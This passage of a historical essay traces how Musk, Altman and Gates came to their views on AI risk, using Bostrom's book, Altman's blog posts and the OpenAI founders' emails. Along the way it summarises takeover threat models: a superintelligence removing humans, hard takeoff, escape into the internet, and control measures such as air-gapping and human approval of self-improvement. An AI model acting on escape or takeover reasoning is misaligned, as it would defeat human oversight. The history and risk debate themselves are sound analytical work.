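Twitter users shared or "favorited" Musk's first tweet thousands of times, and newspapers and websites covered it within days. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that Tech Times and Business Insider had named the centre and Bostrom's institute among the few places studying such risks. *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* best-seller that year. The tweet probably helped sales, but there is no way to tell by how much.

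The Christian Science Monitor quoted a Mashable writer who wondered whether Musk had "rare insight" into the future of AI because of his position in the technology industry. Bostrom's argument does not depend on inside knowledge of any company's progress, but readers could take Musk's tweet recommending the book as a sign that somebody well placed had seen superintelligence coming.

Gates received similar treatment. Emerj, a firm that publishes research on AI in business, later catalogued his statements on the subject. It says his Reddit answer of January 2015, one small mention in a long interview, set off a wave of articles. Not all were friendly. In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), the writer welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015". The open letter also drew wide coverage, and the Future of Life Institute (2015) listed more than a dozen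 outlets in its January newsletter. Quartz named Musk as the letter's author, but according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Oxford researcher Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft.

The Future of Humanity Institute promoted *Superintelligence* with quotations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Its page for the book quoted Gates as saying "I highly recommend this book". It also quoted Musk's "Worth reading" and his call to be super careful, but left out his comparison with nuclear weapons. Both quotations are close to what the men had said. OverDrive's description of Barrat's book opens with the claim that Musk named it "one of 5 books everyone should read about the future", but his August 2014 tweet had said only that it was also worth reading.

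The publicity for a 2018 interview with Bostrom, Real Vision's *Super-Intelligent Machines*, stated that his vision of AI had led Gates and Musk to conclude that superintelligence was the biggest issue facing humanity. Neither man had said this when he recommended the book. Musk had told people to read it and be careful, and Gates had told them to read it because he shared Musk's concern.

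## What executives said about AI before and after reading

Altman published a blog post about AI five months before *Superintelligence* came out, and several more in early 2015. Musk discussed the dangers of AI on television about two weeks before the book was published and raised them repeatedly that autumn. Gates answered a question about superintelligence two months before he recommended the book.

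These dated statements let us track separately how near executives thought AGI was, how much they thought it mattered, and how dangerous they thought it was. If the warnings persuaded executives that AGI was near, they should have predicted an earlier arrival after reading them. Other events could also have caused that change. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, neural networks improved quickly over the following year, and by the winter the press was publishing many warnings about AI.

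### Altman in February 2014

In *AI*, Altman wrote that a friend had asked him at lunch which technology trend he was probably ignoring. Altman answered "artificial intelligence" without thinking much, and on reflection decided that this was probably right.

He then wrote that AI "likely won't work", but added that one could say the same of any new technology. He thought most people were far too pessimistic about AI, which had failed for so long that computer science professors mentioned it with a smirk. If AGI did work, he wrote, it would be "the biggest development in technology ever", so reading Bostrom could hardly have raised his estimate of its importance.

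Altman's main reason for optimism came from Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google. Ng believed that the brain learns everything with a single algorithm, since the part that processes sound can also learn to process sight. If programmers found that algorithm, their software might learn general things too. But Altman also said that it was hard to understand how 100 billion neurons work together, and hard to know how close that goal was.

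Altman also wrote that some private "(or recently acquired)" companies were making impressive progress towards AGI, and that the good ones were very secretive. He probably had DeepMind in mind, which Google had bought the month before. A later account traces the whole post to conversations about DeepMind between Altman and Peter Thiel, whose firm, Founders Fund, had invested in it. The timing fits, but the post mentions neither Thiel nor DeepMind, and Altman said he wrote it because of the question at lunch. If the account is right, DeepMind's sale to Google helped interest Altman in AGI months before Bostrom's book came out. Thiel had also given money to Yudkowsky's research institute, so he could have passed on its warnings in the same conversations, though none appear in the post.

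In 2014, Altman was most puzzled by how a computer could decide what it wanted to do, such as caring on its own about learning to drive a car. He thought this kind of creativity would probably emerge from learning, and wondered whether people should want machines that were conscious in this sense. The best outcome he could think of was for computers to become very good at doing things and people to become very good at thinking. He did not mention extinction or loss of control.

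The post is a short answer to a question about trends, so he may have had worries that he didn't mention. It is still the only detailed statement of his views from before the book to compare with what he wrote a year later.

### "Machine intelligence"

In early 2015, Altman's *Technology predictions* listed forecasts that had proved wrong, though he admitted that some of the quotations were probably apocryphal. Lord Kelvin had called X-rays a hoax, and Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years. The last forecast, which Altman attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015", was that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous".

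He had just argued against those people in a two-part post called "Machine intelligence". He had meant to write only the second part, about what governments should do, but the friends who read his drafts convinced him that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

Altman opened the first part by calling superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought some other disasters, such as the release of an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that an SMI would not need to hate people to kill them. It might have some other goal that required the resources people use, or it might remove them because they were in the way, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. This is close to Bostrom's argument that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, and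 Altman recommended Bostrom's book immediately afterward.

Developers usually give a learning program a "fitness function", a measure of success to maximise. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, Altman had learned that programs often maximise it in ways nobody predicted. He expected somebody would eventually tell a program to survive and reproduce. If machines then replaced people, evolution would in some sense be working as designed, but he felt people should fight it.

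His statements about when SMI would arrive varied. He wrote that it felt "many, many years away" to most people in the field and called it "probably still decades away" himself, but he also found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether it would take ten years or a hundred. He added that because nobody understood how human intelligence works, researchers trying to emulate it could be completely off track or "one algorithm away". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to be sure that SMI would never come or was definitely very far off.

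| Question | February 2014 | Early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Will it work? | It "likely won't", but it might | Very likely at some point |
| When? | Difficult to say how close it is | Probably decades away, with a very wide range |
| How much does it matter? | The biggest development in technology ever | It could end humanity or solve many of its serious problems |
| How dangerous is it? | No mention of extinction | Probably the greatest threat to human existence |

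Altman's answers about danger changed most. He also became more confident that advanced AI would arrive eventually, although the comparison is loose because he wrote about "AI" and AGI in 2014 and about superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) in 2015. His answer about timing hardly changed. He was unsure of the date both before and after Bostrom's book appeared, and "decades away" is consistent with the book's survey figures.

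In one passage, an argument about takeoff may have affected Altman's sense of timing. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is a powerful force", which made it difficult to have strong opinions about ten years versus a hundred. Bostrom separates takeoff speed from timing, since in his account self-improvement mainly speeds up what happens after human-level AI and does little to bring human-level AI closer. Altman treated the possible speed of the last stage as a reason to doubt estimates of the whole timeline. A reader who reasons this way will take early dates more seriously, even if Bostrom's book gives no new reason to expect them.

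Altman also described the curve differently from Bostrom, who had offered similar curves only as illustrations. Altman called progress in machine intelligence "a double exponential function", because human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially and self-improving software would too. He said progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", but added that the change might be so gradual that people barely noticed it.

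### What could have changed Altman's mind

Altman did not write about extinction in February 2014. Bostrom's book came out in July, and by early 2015 Altman was making one of its central arguments and praising it as the best thing he had seen on the topic. This timing is consistent with the book having influenced him. Of the three executives, he provides the strongest case that the book changed a belief, in his case about the danger of AI.

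He gave different reasons for taking the technology itself more seriously. In a footnote, he suggested that readers who wanted to guess a date consider computing power and algorithms. For computing power, he gave rough figures for the human brain: 100 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses and an average of five firings per neuron per second. These figures imply about 500 trillion signals across synapses each second. He asked readers to estimate when a computer would have the memory and speed to simulate this, but did not offer a year himself.

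He wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results) had done better than he expected. His examples were programs that captioned photographs of complex scenes and programs that beat people at video games without having seen the games before, using only the screen and the controls. He was surprised that most people were so unimpressed. Learning from unlabelled data remained a weak point, but researchers he had spoken to were optimistic about it. He drew all of this from watching the field and talking to the people in it.

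He also kept some of his ideas from 2014. He repeated the theory that one algorithm accounts for all intelligence, and added that it had excited his undergraduate adviser. He complained again that people stop calling something intelligent once a computer can do it. Creativity had puzzled him a year earlier, but he now thought it might be "an emergent property of a small number of algorithms" running on a lot of computing power. So he had sketched most of his case that AGI was possible before *Superintelligence* came out, and recent results had made that case look stronger.

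Altman could also have learned the arguments about danger from other people. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The others included Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Their comments on the drafts cannot have started his worry, since he had already written a proposal to regulate SMI, but he may have discussed the subject with them earlier. He also referred to the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, about whether people could keep a clever machine confined if it could talk to them. Yudkowsky had popularised these years before, so Altman may have read the older online writings as well as Bostrom's book.

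Critics have since claimed that Altman echoed Musk's language to win him over. If so, the posts would be less reliable evidence of what Altman believed.

### From regulation towards a "good AI"

Altman's policy proposals provide another way to judge what he took from the book. In the second part of "Machine intelligence", he asked the US government and all others to regulate SMI. Before the two posts, in an article on economic growth, he had already written that he wanted less regulation in general but "a lot more" of it for AI. He now made five suggestions:

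1. Regulators should look around the world for groups that are training a powerful machine intelligence or already getting help from one. Companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without having to reveal how.
2. Past a certain point, developers should work only on computers cut off from networks, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
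3. The first SMI should have rules against harming humanity. It should detect other SMIs under development without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Governments should give plenty of money to groups that comply, especially for safety research.
5. Over the longer term, people should work out how to live safely with SMI, perhaps by merging with it.

He admitted that nobody knew how to carry out the third suggestion, and he doubted that the second would prevent anything except accidents. The third also conflicts with one outcome Bostrom describes, a singleton, which is a single agency at the top of the world order. A machine that may only watch its rivals cannot suppress them, so its owner could not use it to create a singleton.

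Altman accepted that being first mattered. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman machine intelligence seemed very important. He dismissed the fear that rules would let another country get there first, since American companies had a "huge head start". This resembles Bostrom's reasoning about leads, though Altman could have learned the value of being early from investing in start-ups.

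Shortly before these posts, Altman gave the clearest hint of a project of his own in an essay called "The Software Revolution". He argued that the atomic bomb had taught people the wrong lesson. Building one took the resources of a nation because enriching uranium needs so much energy, whereas a few hundred people with laptops in an office building might be able to develop an AI that could end human life. He believed people could not stop technological progress, so he proposed sensible laws and hard work to keep the good side ahead. If people could make a bad AI, he wrote, they might also be able to make "a good AI that stops the bad one".

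In that sentence, Altman treats fear of AI as a reason to build it, which Bostrom had not recommended. Altman offered the idea as an example of how to keep the good side ahead of bad actors, alongside the suggestion that scientists who can synthesise new diseases may also be able to synthesise vaccines. He did not yet say that he should build the good AI himself, or that anyone should own it, but by May 2015 he was emailing Musk about having Y Combinator start such a project.

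### Musk and DeepMind

Musk's concern about AI is harder to connect with reading, because it began earlier. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and invited him to his rocket factory. There, Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if a war, an asteroid or a collapse of civilisation struck the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, because machines might surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

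Accounts differ on the year Musk invested in DeepMind, but he did so before Google bought the company in January 2014. In Isaacson's telling, a conversation with Demis Hassabis, who was building AGI, persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous at least a year and a half before *Superintelligence* came out, and also before Barrat's 2013 book.

A few weeks after the canteen conversation, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and the two began to talk regularly about the dangers of AI late at night. At Musk's birthday party in 2013, he argued that without safeguards AI could make the human species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since this would be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favouring his own species.

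When Musk heard at the end of that year that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek of Founders Fund tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, the two men went into an upstairs closet and talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk argued that Page should not be the one to control the future of AI. So Musk already thought it mattered who controlled AGI, and was willing to raise money to influence who did, months before Bostrom's chapters on the first project's advantage were published.

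Isaacson based this account on interviews given years later, and both Musk and Hassabis had reason to remember themselves as farsighted. An interview from the time supports part of it. On 17 June 2014, Musk told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to watch what was happening in AI. Entrepreneur reported the next day that he denied seeking "any investment return". He compared the risk to the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system turns on humanity. Fortune (2017) quoted him as saying there were "some scary outcomes" and that people should try to make sure the outcomes were good. The interviewers asked what he could do about the dangers, and he said he didn't know. When one of them suggested escaping to Mars, he replied that the AI would follow people there pretty quickly.

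Musk described the investments as a way of getting information, so they do not show that he had read a warning and decided that AGI was worth owning. They still helped pay for research towards AGI. Vicarious was trying to design a computer that could think like a person, according to Bednar, a reporter for the science news site redOrbit.

Musk had discussed these ideas with Bostrom before the book was published, so he may have learned its arguments in conversation or from a draft. This early exposure could have affected what he told CNBC, but it is less likely to have caused his first alarm if the meeting with Hassabis happened as Isaacson describes it.

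### Musk's five-year warning

Musk's public language became much stronger after June. In August he compared AI with nuclear weapons, and in October he said at an MIT event that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that by developing it "we are summoning the demon". He had also begun to raise the subject unprompted. CNBC's interviewers had asked him about his investment in Vicarious, but in August he chose to tell his Twitter followers about Bostrom's book. Reading it may well have made him more willing to speak out, because a respected Oxford philosopher had now made the case at length, though it need not have changed what he believed.

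Musk gave his first clear estimate of timing in November, in a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge. It was posted beneath *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation with Lanier prompted by news reports of warnings from Musk and Hawking. A Reddit user saved a screenshot before the comment disappeared. Bednar reported that Musk's representatives confirmed to the technology site Re/code that he had written it. He had emailed it to Edge's founder, John Brockman, and had not meant it for publication.

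SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reproduced the text of Musk's warning. He wrote that artificial general intelligence was advancing "incredibly fast", at a pace "close to exponential", and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* leaves out the word "general". SlashGear's wording makes better sense, since Musk then said he was not referring to narrow AI.

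He evidently had very advanced systems in mind. He did not say what the dangerous event would be, and a system well short of human level could do serious harm, but he went on to say that the leading AI companies believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet. He said that this "remains to be seen".

This is the shortest timeline that any of the three executives gave in this period. Musk attributed it to his contact with DeepMind and did not mention a book. He had held a stake in DeepMind and sat on a "safety council" that Page set up after Google bought the company. The council met once, at SpaceX, with Hassabis present. According to Isaacson, Musk concluded that the council was worthless and began to hold dinners about how to counter Google and promote AI safety. Isaacson's account of these events does not mention Bostrom.

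Bostrom's dates were also very different. Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed the point that same month in the institute's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI scientists, who gave it even odds of arriving by 2050. He denied that the case for worrying depended on exponential progress in AI. He argued that work should begin early even if AGI was unlikely "in the next decade or two," because safety might take several decades of careful preparation.

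A careful reader would therefore have had trouble getting an estimate of five to ten years from *Superintelligence*. Barrat's book, whose publicity talked about AI arriving within a decade, is a more plausible written source, but nothing in Musk's comment points to it, and he named another source himself.

MIRI also provides the best contemporary evidence that Bostrom's book influenced public warnings about AI. Muehlhauser wrote that the much-repeated comments by Musk and Hawking "seem to have been heavily informed by" the book. He knew the arguments well, so his impression that Musk was using them deserves some weight. But he was judging by resemblance, which is unreliable here because people who had discussed the same ideas for years would sound alike whether or not they had read one another. Hawking had published his own warning two months before the book came out.

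Musk wrote in the Edge comment that he was normally "super pro technology" and had "never raised this issue until recent months". He probably meant that he had only recently raised it in public. Taken literally, the sentence would date the start of his alarm to about the time he read Bostrom and suggest that the book prompted it, but the CNBC interview came before the book, and by Isaacson's account Musk had been arguing with Page about AI since 2012.

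### Gates on Reddit

On 28 January 2015 Gates answered questions from Reddit users. One asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Gates ignored the part about encryption. He wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", he wrote, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were not worried.

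He gave no year for the first stage, but another answer in the session suggests roughly when he expected it. Design News (2015) quoted him as saying that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and that robots would be able to pick fruit or move a hospital patient. He expected people to use robots very widely once seeing and moving were easy for them. If that stage began around 2025, "a few decades" more would put the dangerous stage between the 2040s and the 2060s, which is about the time the experts in Bostrom's surveys expected human-level AI, or a little after it.

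Gates wrote this two months after the press spread Musk's warning of danger within five to ten years. He agreed with Musk that superintelligence was worth worrying about, but expected it to become a concern several decades later than Musk did. An executive could therefore be persuaded of the danger, and say so in public, without adopting a short timeline.

There is little evidence that a book prompted Gates's answer. His use of the phrase "super intelligence" doesn't suggest he had read Bostrom, because the user's question had already used it. Gates named Musk as someone he agreed with, and did not recommend *Superintelligence* until the end of March. He may have read it by January without saying so. He may also have picked up the concern from Musk, who could have got it from his conversation with Hassabis as easily as from Bostrom.

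Gates does not seem to have taken his worry from Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft's research laboratory, either. The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* noted that he was contradicting Horvitz, who did not fundamentally see AI as a threat. About a quarter of Horvitz's team's resources went into AI. Close contact with people building the technology had alarmed Musk, but Horvitz, who was building it himself, remained calm. Gates's worry did not make him want to stop developing AI, and in the same session, Cosmos reported, he outlined Microsoft's plans for it in the nearer future.

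Gates's surviving statements about AI from before Bostrom's book concern its value, not its danger, so we can't tell from them whether the book changed his view of the risk. In 2004, a decade before the book, he told university students that a breakthrough that enabled machines to learn would be worth ten Microsofts. He was still enthusiastic in 2016, when he called AI the "holy grail" of computer science.

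After Gates recommended the book, his concern shifted from the strength of the machines, which had worried him in January 2015, to who would control them. In another Reddit session, in March 2016, a user asked whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI posed an existential threat and needed regulation. Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* quotes Gates's reply that danger arises "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence". Gates thought regulation was worth discussing but had seen no concrete proposal for it, although Altman had published five suggestions a year earlier.

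Gates could have gotten this concern from Bostrom's chapters on a decisive strategic advantage, or from the announcement of OpenAI three months earlier, since its founders wanted to keep any one company from controlling AI. He attributed the view to Musk and Hawking and again did not mention a book.

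## Private emails among OpenAI's founders, 2015–2018

By the end of March 2015, Musk, Altman and Gates had all publicly recommended Bostrom's book, and Altman had asked governments to regulate the technology it warned about. Two months later, Altman wrote privately to Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should build that technology. The emails that followed among Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever are the best surviving record of how OpenAI's founders reasoned as they decided what to do. The other three may not have been entirely candid, since they were often writing to Musk, whose money they needed.

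### How the emails became public

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued in 2024. Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, reported that Musk was seeking more than $130 billion and accused Altman and Brockman of swindling him and betraying the company's founding mission. OpenAI (2024) responded on 5 March 2024 with *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post that quoted his own emails against him. Court filings from the case contained more emails, including Altman's first proposal, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails published in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. On 13 December 2024 OpenAI published a longer selection in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarised the exhibits as the court released them. A reader's compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman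 and OpenAI blog)*, collects the emails from the 2024 filings and OpenAI's two posts.

The two sides were arguing about whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity and whether Musk had wanted to control it, so they chose emails about those questions and had little reason to look for ones about what the founders had read. The scarcity of book titles in the published emails is therefore weak evidence that books played no part. The founders also settled a good deal by phone and in person, and OpenAI blacked out some names and passages in its December selection.

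The emails' wording can differ between copies. In the court's copy of a September 2017 email, Sutskever refers to a commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", while OpenAI's copy has "even the non-solicit agreement". This difference hardly matters, but it is a reason to check important phrases against more than one copy.

Altman and Musk knew of Bostrom's book by the time they began writing to each other about a laboratory, but it is harder to tell whether a given idea in the emails came from it. Someone could want to beat Google, or to stop one company from becoming too powerful, without having read Bostrom. An email is better evidence of influence when it contains an idea peculiar to the writing on AI risk, such as a hard takeoff or the control problem.

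### "Someone other than Google"

Altman emailed Musk his first proposal on the evening of 25 May 2015. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. He suggested that a non-profit hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the staff would be paid like people at a successful start-up. He added that they would obviously comply with and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

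Altman did not say why it mattered who came first. One possible reason is Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, in which the first project might gain control of the world. If Hanson was right that no project could pull so far ahead, it would matter much less whether Google was first. But Altman was also an investor who backed small companies against large ones, and he could easily have written the sentence without Bostrom's influence. In the May email, he turned his earlier remark about building "a good AI that stops the bad one" into a plan, with a possible builder and a named rival.

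Altman's reasoning leaves out the possibility that people may still be able to slow AI down or influence how companies build it, even if nobody can stop it forever. He had argued for doing so in his posts on regulation a few months earlier. A new laboratory also adds a competitor to the existing projects, and Bostrom had warned that such competition gives projects reason to skimp on safety. Altman did not mention this danger in the email.

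The comparison with the Manhattan Project is odd for a similar reason. The United States started the project largely because it feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and an arms race with the Soviet Union followed. Altman had contrasted AI with the bomb in "The Software Revolution", but in May he seems to have invoked the Manhattan Project mainly for its ambition.

### The plan of June 2015

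A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The mission was to create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future "that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed starting with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View.

The researchers would receive a salary and shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

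Three of those five had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*. Altman did not explain his choices. He may have chosen Gates partly because Gates had recommended the book, but all five men were also rich or well connected, and by October Altman was hoping for a donation from Gates. By November he was planning a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, and the plan was for the three of them to elect two outsiders later.

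The phrase about a distributed future is closer to the risk literature than anything in the May email. Altman was comparing a world in which many people have powerful AI with one run from a single point, and judging the first to be safer. The second is what Bostrom calls a singleton. Bostrom does not assume a singleton would be bad, and he worries more that nobody will be able to control the machine at all. Altman's mission statement does not address that worry, only how people should use the AI.

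The plan is also in tension with Altman's goal of eventually distributing power. If the first general AI gave its owner a decisive advantage, the foundation would hold that advantage, and five unelected people would decide how to use it.

Altman's "for the good of the world" is much the same idea as Bostrom's common good principle. Bostrom hoped that rival projects would commit to the principle early, before any of them knew which would win, whereas Altman wrote it into the ownership of one new project. None of the founders' emails discussed here proposes an agreement with Google or DeepMind. Musk may have ruled out such an agreement because, by Isaacson's account, he had already sat on DeepMind's safety council and decided it was worthless.

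Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation. In early 2015 he had presented regulation as the thing to do about AI, but by June he thought it best to release the letter only after the laboratory was under way. It would go out with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out.

### Charity or company

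In October 2015, according to The Verge, Altman suggested that he and Musk become the first members of a safety board. The board would act as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, a phrase that recalls the two keys needed to launch some nuclear missiles. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

On 20 November Altman described a Delaware non-profit called YC AI. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology "that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk objected to the structure because he thought the laboratory should be independent of Y Combinator, and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

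OpenAI published that email in December 2024 as proof that Musk had questioned the non-profit from the start. A trial exhibit released in 2026 shows that his view was less settled than OpenAI's selection suggested. It contains another email, written in the same month as the first, in which Musk suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3" (a tax-exempt charity) that would focus on the arrival of strong AI "distributed widely to humanity".

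In that second email, Musk made the clearest statement by any of the founders that a belief about danger led them to act. He wrote that he would give the project whatever time was useful, even at the expense of Tesla and SpaceX. If he really believed that this was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He did not say where the belief had come from. "Existential" is a term from Bostrom's field that Musk had been using in public for a year, but "near-term" goes well beyond Bostrom's claims and fits the warning about DeepMind that Musk had sent to Edge in 2014.

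Elon Musk proposed to call the laboratory Freemind because it would make digital intelligence freely available to all, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In Tolkien's novels, that ring gives its wearer power over those who wear the other rings. The image fits a singleton well, but a reference to *The Lord of the Rings* doesn't show that Musk took the idea from a book about superintelligence.

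Brockman came closest to Bostrom's advice on collaboration. On 22 November he sent Musk a draft announcement, saying he hoped OpenAI could enter the field as "a neutral group", work widely with others, and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was probably the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk was more concerned with how OpenAI would look beside its competitors, and wanted to announce a much larger budget "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" (Fortune, 2024).

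### Alexander's case against openness

OpenAI's founders announced the organization on 11 December 2015. Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs instead of a few, and that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a villain he called Dr. Evil. Altman replied that because most people are good, having many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

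Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander attacked this plan in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He recommended *Superintelligence* to his readers and used its arguments against people who, he noted, had read it too. He began with a parable in which idealists in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household. The bomb tends to explode if the builder makes a mistake, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

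Alexander thought Levy and the founders were wrong to talk about who would "use" a superintelligence, as if people were sure to be able to control it. He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for years if necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the easier job and would win any fair race, so the hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her the advantage. If Dr. Good publishes her discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the testing and switch the machine on, so the pace of development depends on whoever is most careless.

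The argument depends on takeoff speed. Alexander agreed that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, there will be many AIs of similar strength, and it makes sense to worry about who owns them. In a hard takeoff, little time passes between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controls anything, so giving everybody an AI does little good. He thought a hard takeoff was quite possible. Evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He suggested that engineers might need to find only a few basic principles, and could then reach human level and beyond by adding more simulated neurons.

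That last step is the weakest. It assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, would be low near the human level, and Bostrom had conceded that nobody knew whether it would be. But Alexander could make his case without showing that a hard takeoff was likely, as long as he showed that openness would do far more harm if one happened than good if it didn't.

He considered three fears the founders might have. The first was a monopoly, but he argued that Microsoft had once seemed unbeatable too, and Apple and Google had overtaken it. The second was that the rich would benefit most, to which he replied that software costs almost nothing to copy. The third was that a company would become stronger than the government. He thought the government would normally notice and step in, unless the AI improved too fast for anyone to react, and in that case publishing the research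 would be most dangerous.

This last point exposes a difficulty in what Altman had told Levy. The danger he described, one AI becoming a billion times more powerful than all others, can arise only in a fast takeoff, where that AI pulls away very quickly. But his remedy of many AIs that check one another works only if takeoff is slow enough that none of them can pull away.

Alexander also guessed that the founders had started OpenAI as "an act of desperation" because they wanted at least some safety research to happen. People in the field had told him that competition was increasing, though he had hoped that everyone involved would be smart enough to cooperate. He didn't know that Altman had privately proposed a Manhattan Project for AI seven months before Alexander wrote a parable about one.

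### The founders read the essay

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket and to object to OpenAI's open-source policy. He wrote that making AI open source was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", and that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay, said he was sure Musk had seen it, and asked for his counter-arguments. Hassabis's name was blacked out when the email first became public, but it appears in the trial exhibit, which the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprinted in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). The Verge's summary misquotes "the safety problem" as "the AI problem", which obscures that his objection was about safety.

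Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman within minutes, and Sutskever replied less than an hour later. He accurately summarized the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute the argument, and wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

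This exchange is the best evidence in the emails that writing about superintelligence reached the founders' discussions of company policy. All four received the essay, and one answered it in its own terms. The essay came from the head of the laboratory they had set out to beat, who used it to argue against what they were doing.

The essay's effect on the policy is less certain, because the founders already had reservations about openness. In June 2015 Altman had expected an "ongoing conversation" about which work to publish. The second key and the proposed bylaw on dangerous technology also came before the essay. Over the winter, the founders became more willing to state these reservations outside the group. In December Altman had told Levy that everything would be available to everyone. In March 2016 Brockman wrote, in draft answers for a *Wired* fact-checker, that giving research away was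 best in the short term but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the answers. The essay and the exchange about it may have prompted the more careful wording, though Brockman could have drawn it from the founders' earlier plans.

They also had a competitive reason for sharing less. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, told Musk that a laboratory that published its research but could not compete with Google might be helping Google "for free". This argument supports the same policy as Sutskever's but does not involve takeoff.

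In March 2024, OpenAI published a post quoting Sutskever's reply to show that Musk had never understood the mission to include open-sourcing AGI. The passage quoted in the body of the post omits the reply's opening about a hard takeoff, so readers cannot tell that Sutskever was answering an argument about safety. It also omits his remark about recruitment, which was a practical motive for being open in the meantime.

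### "One mind to rule the world"

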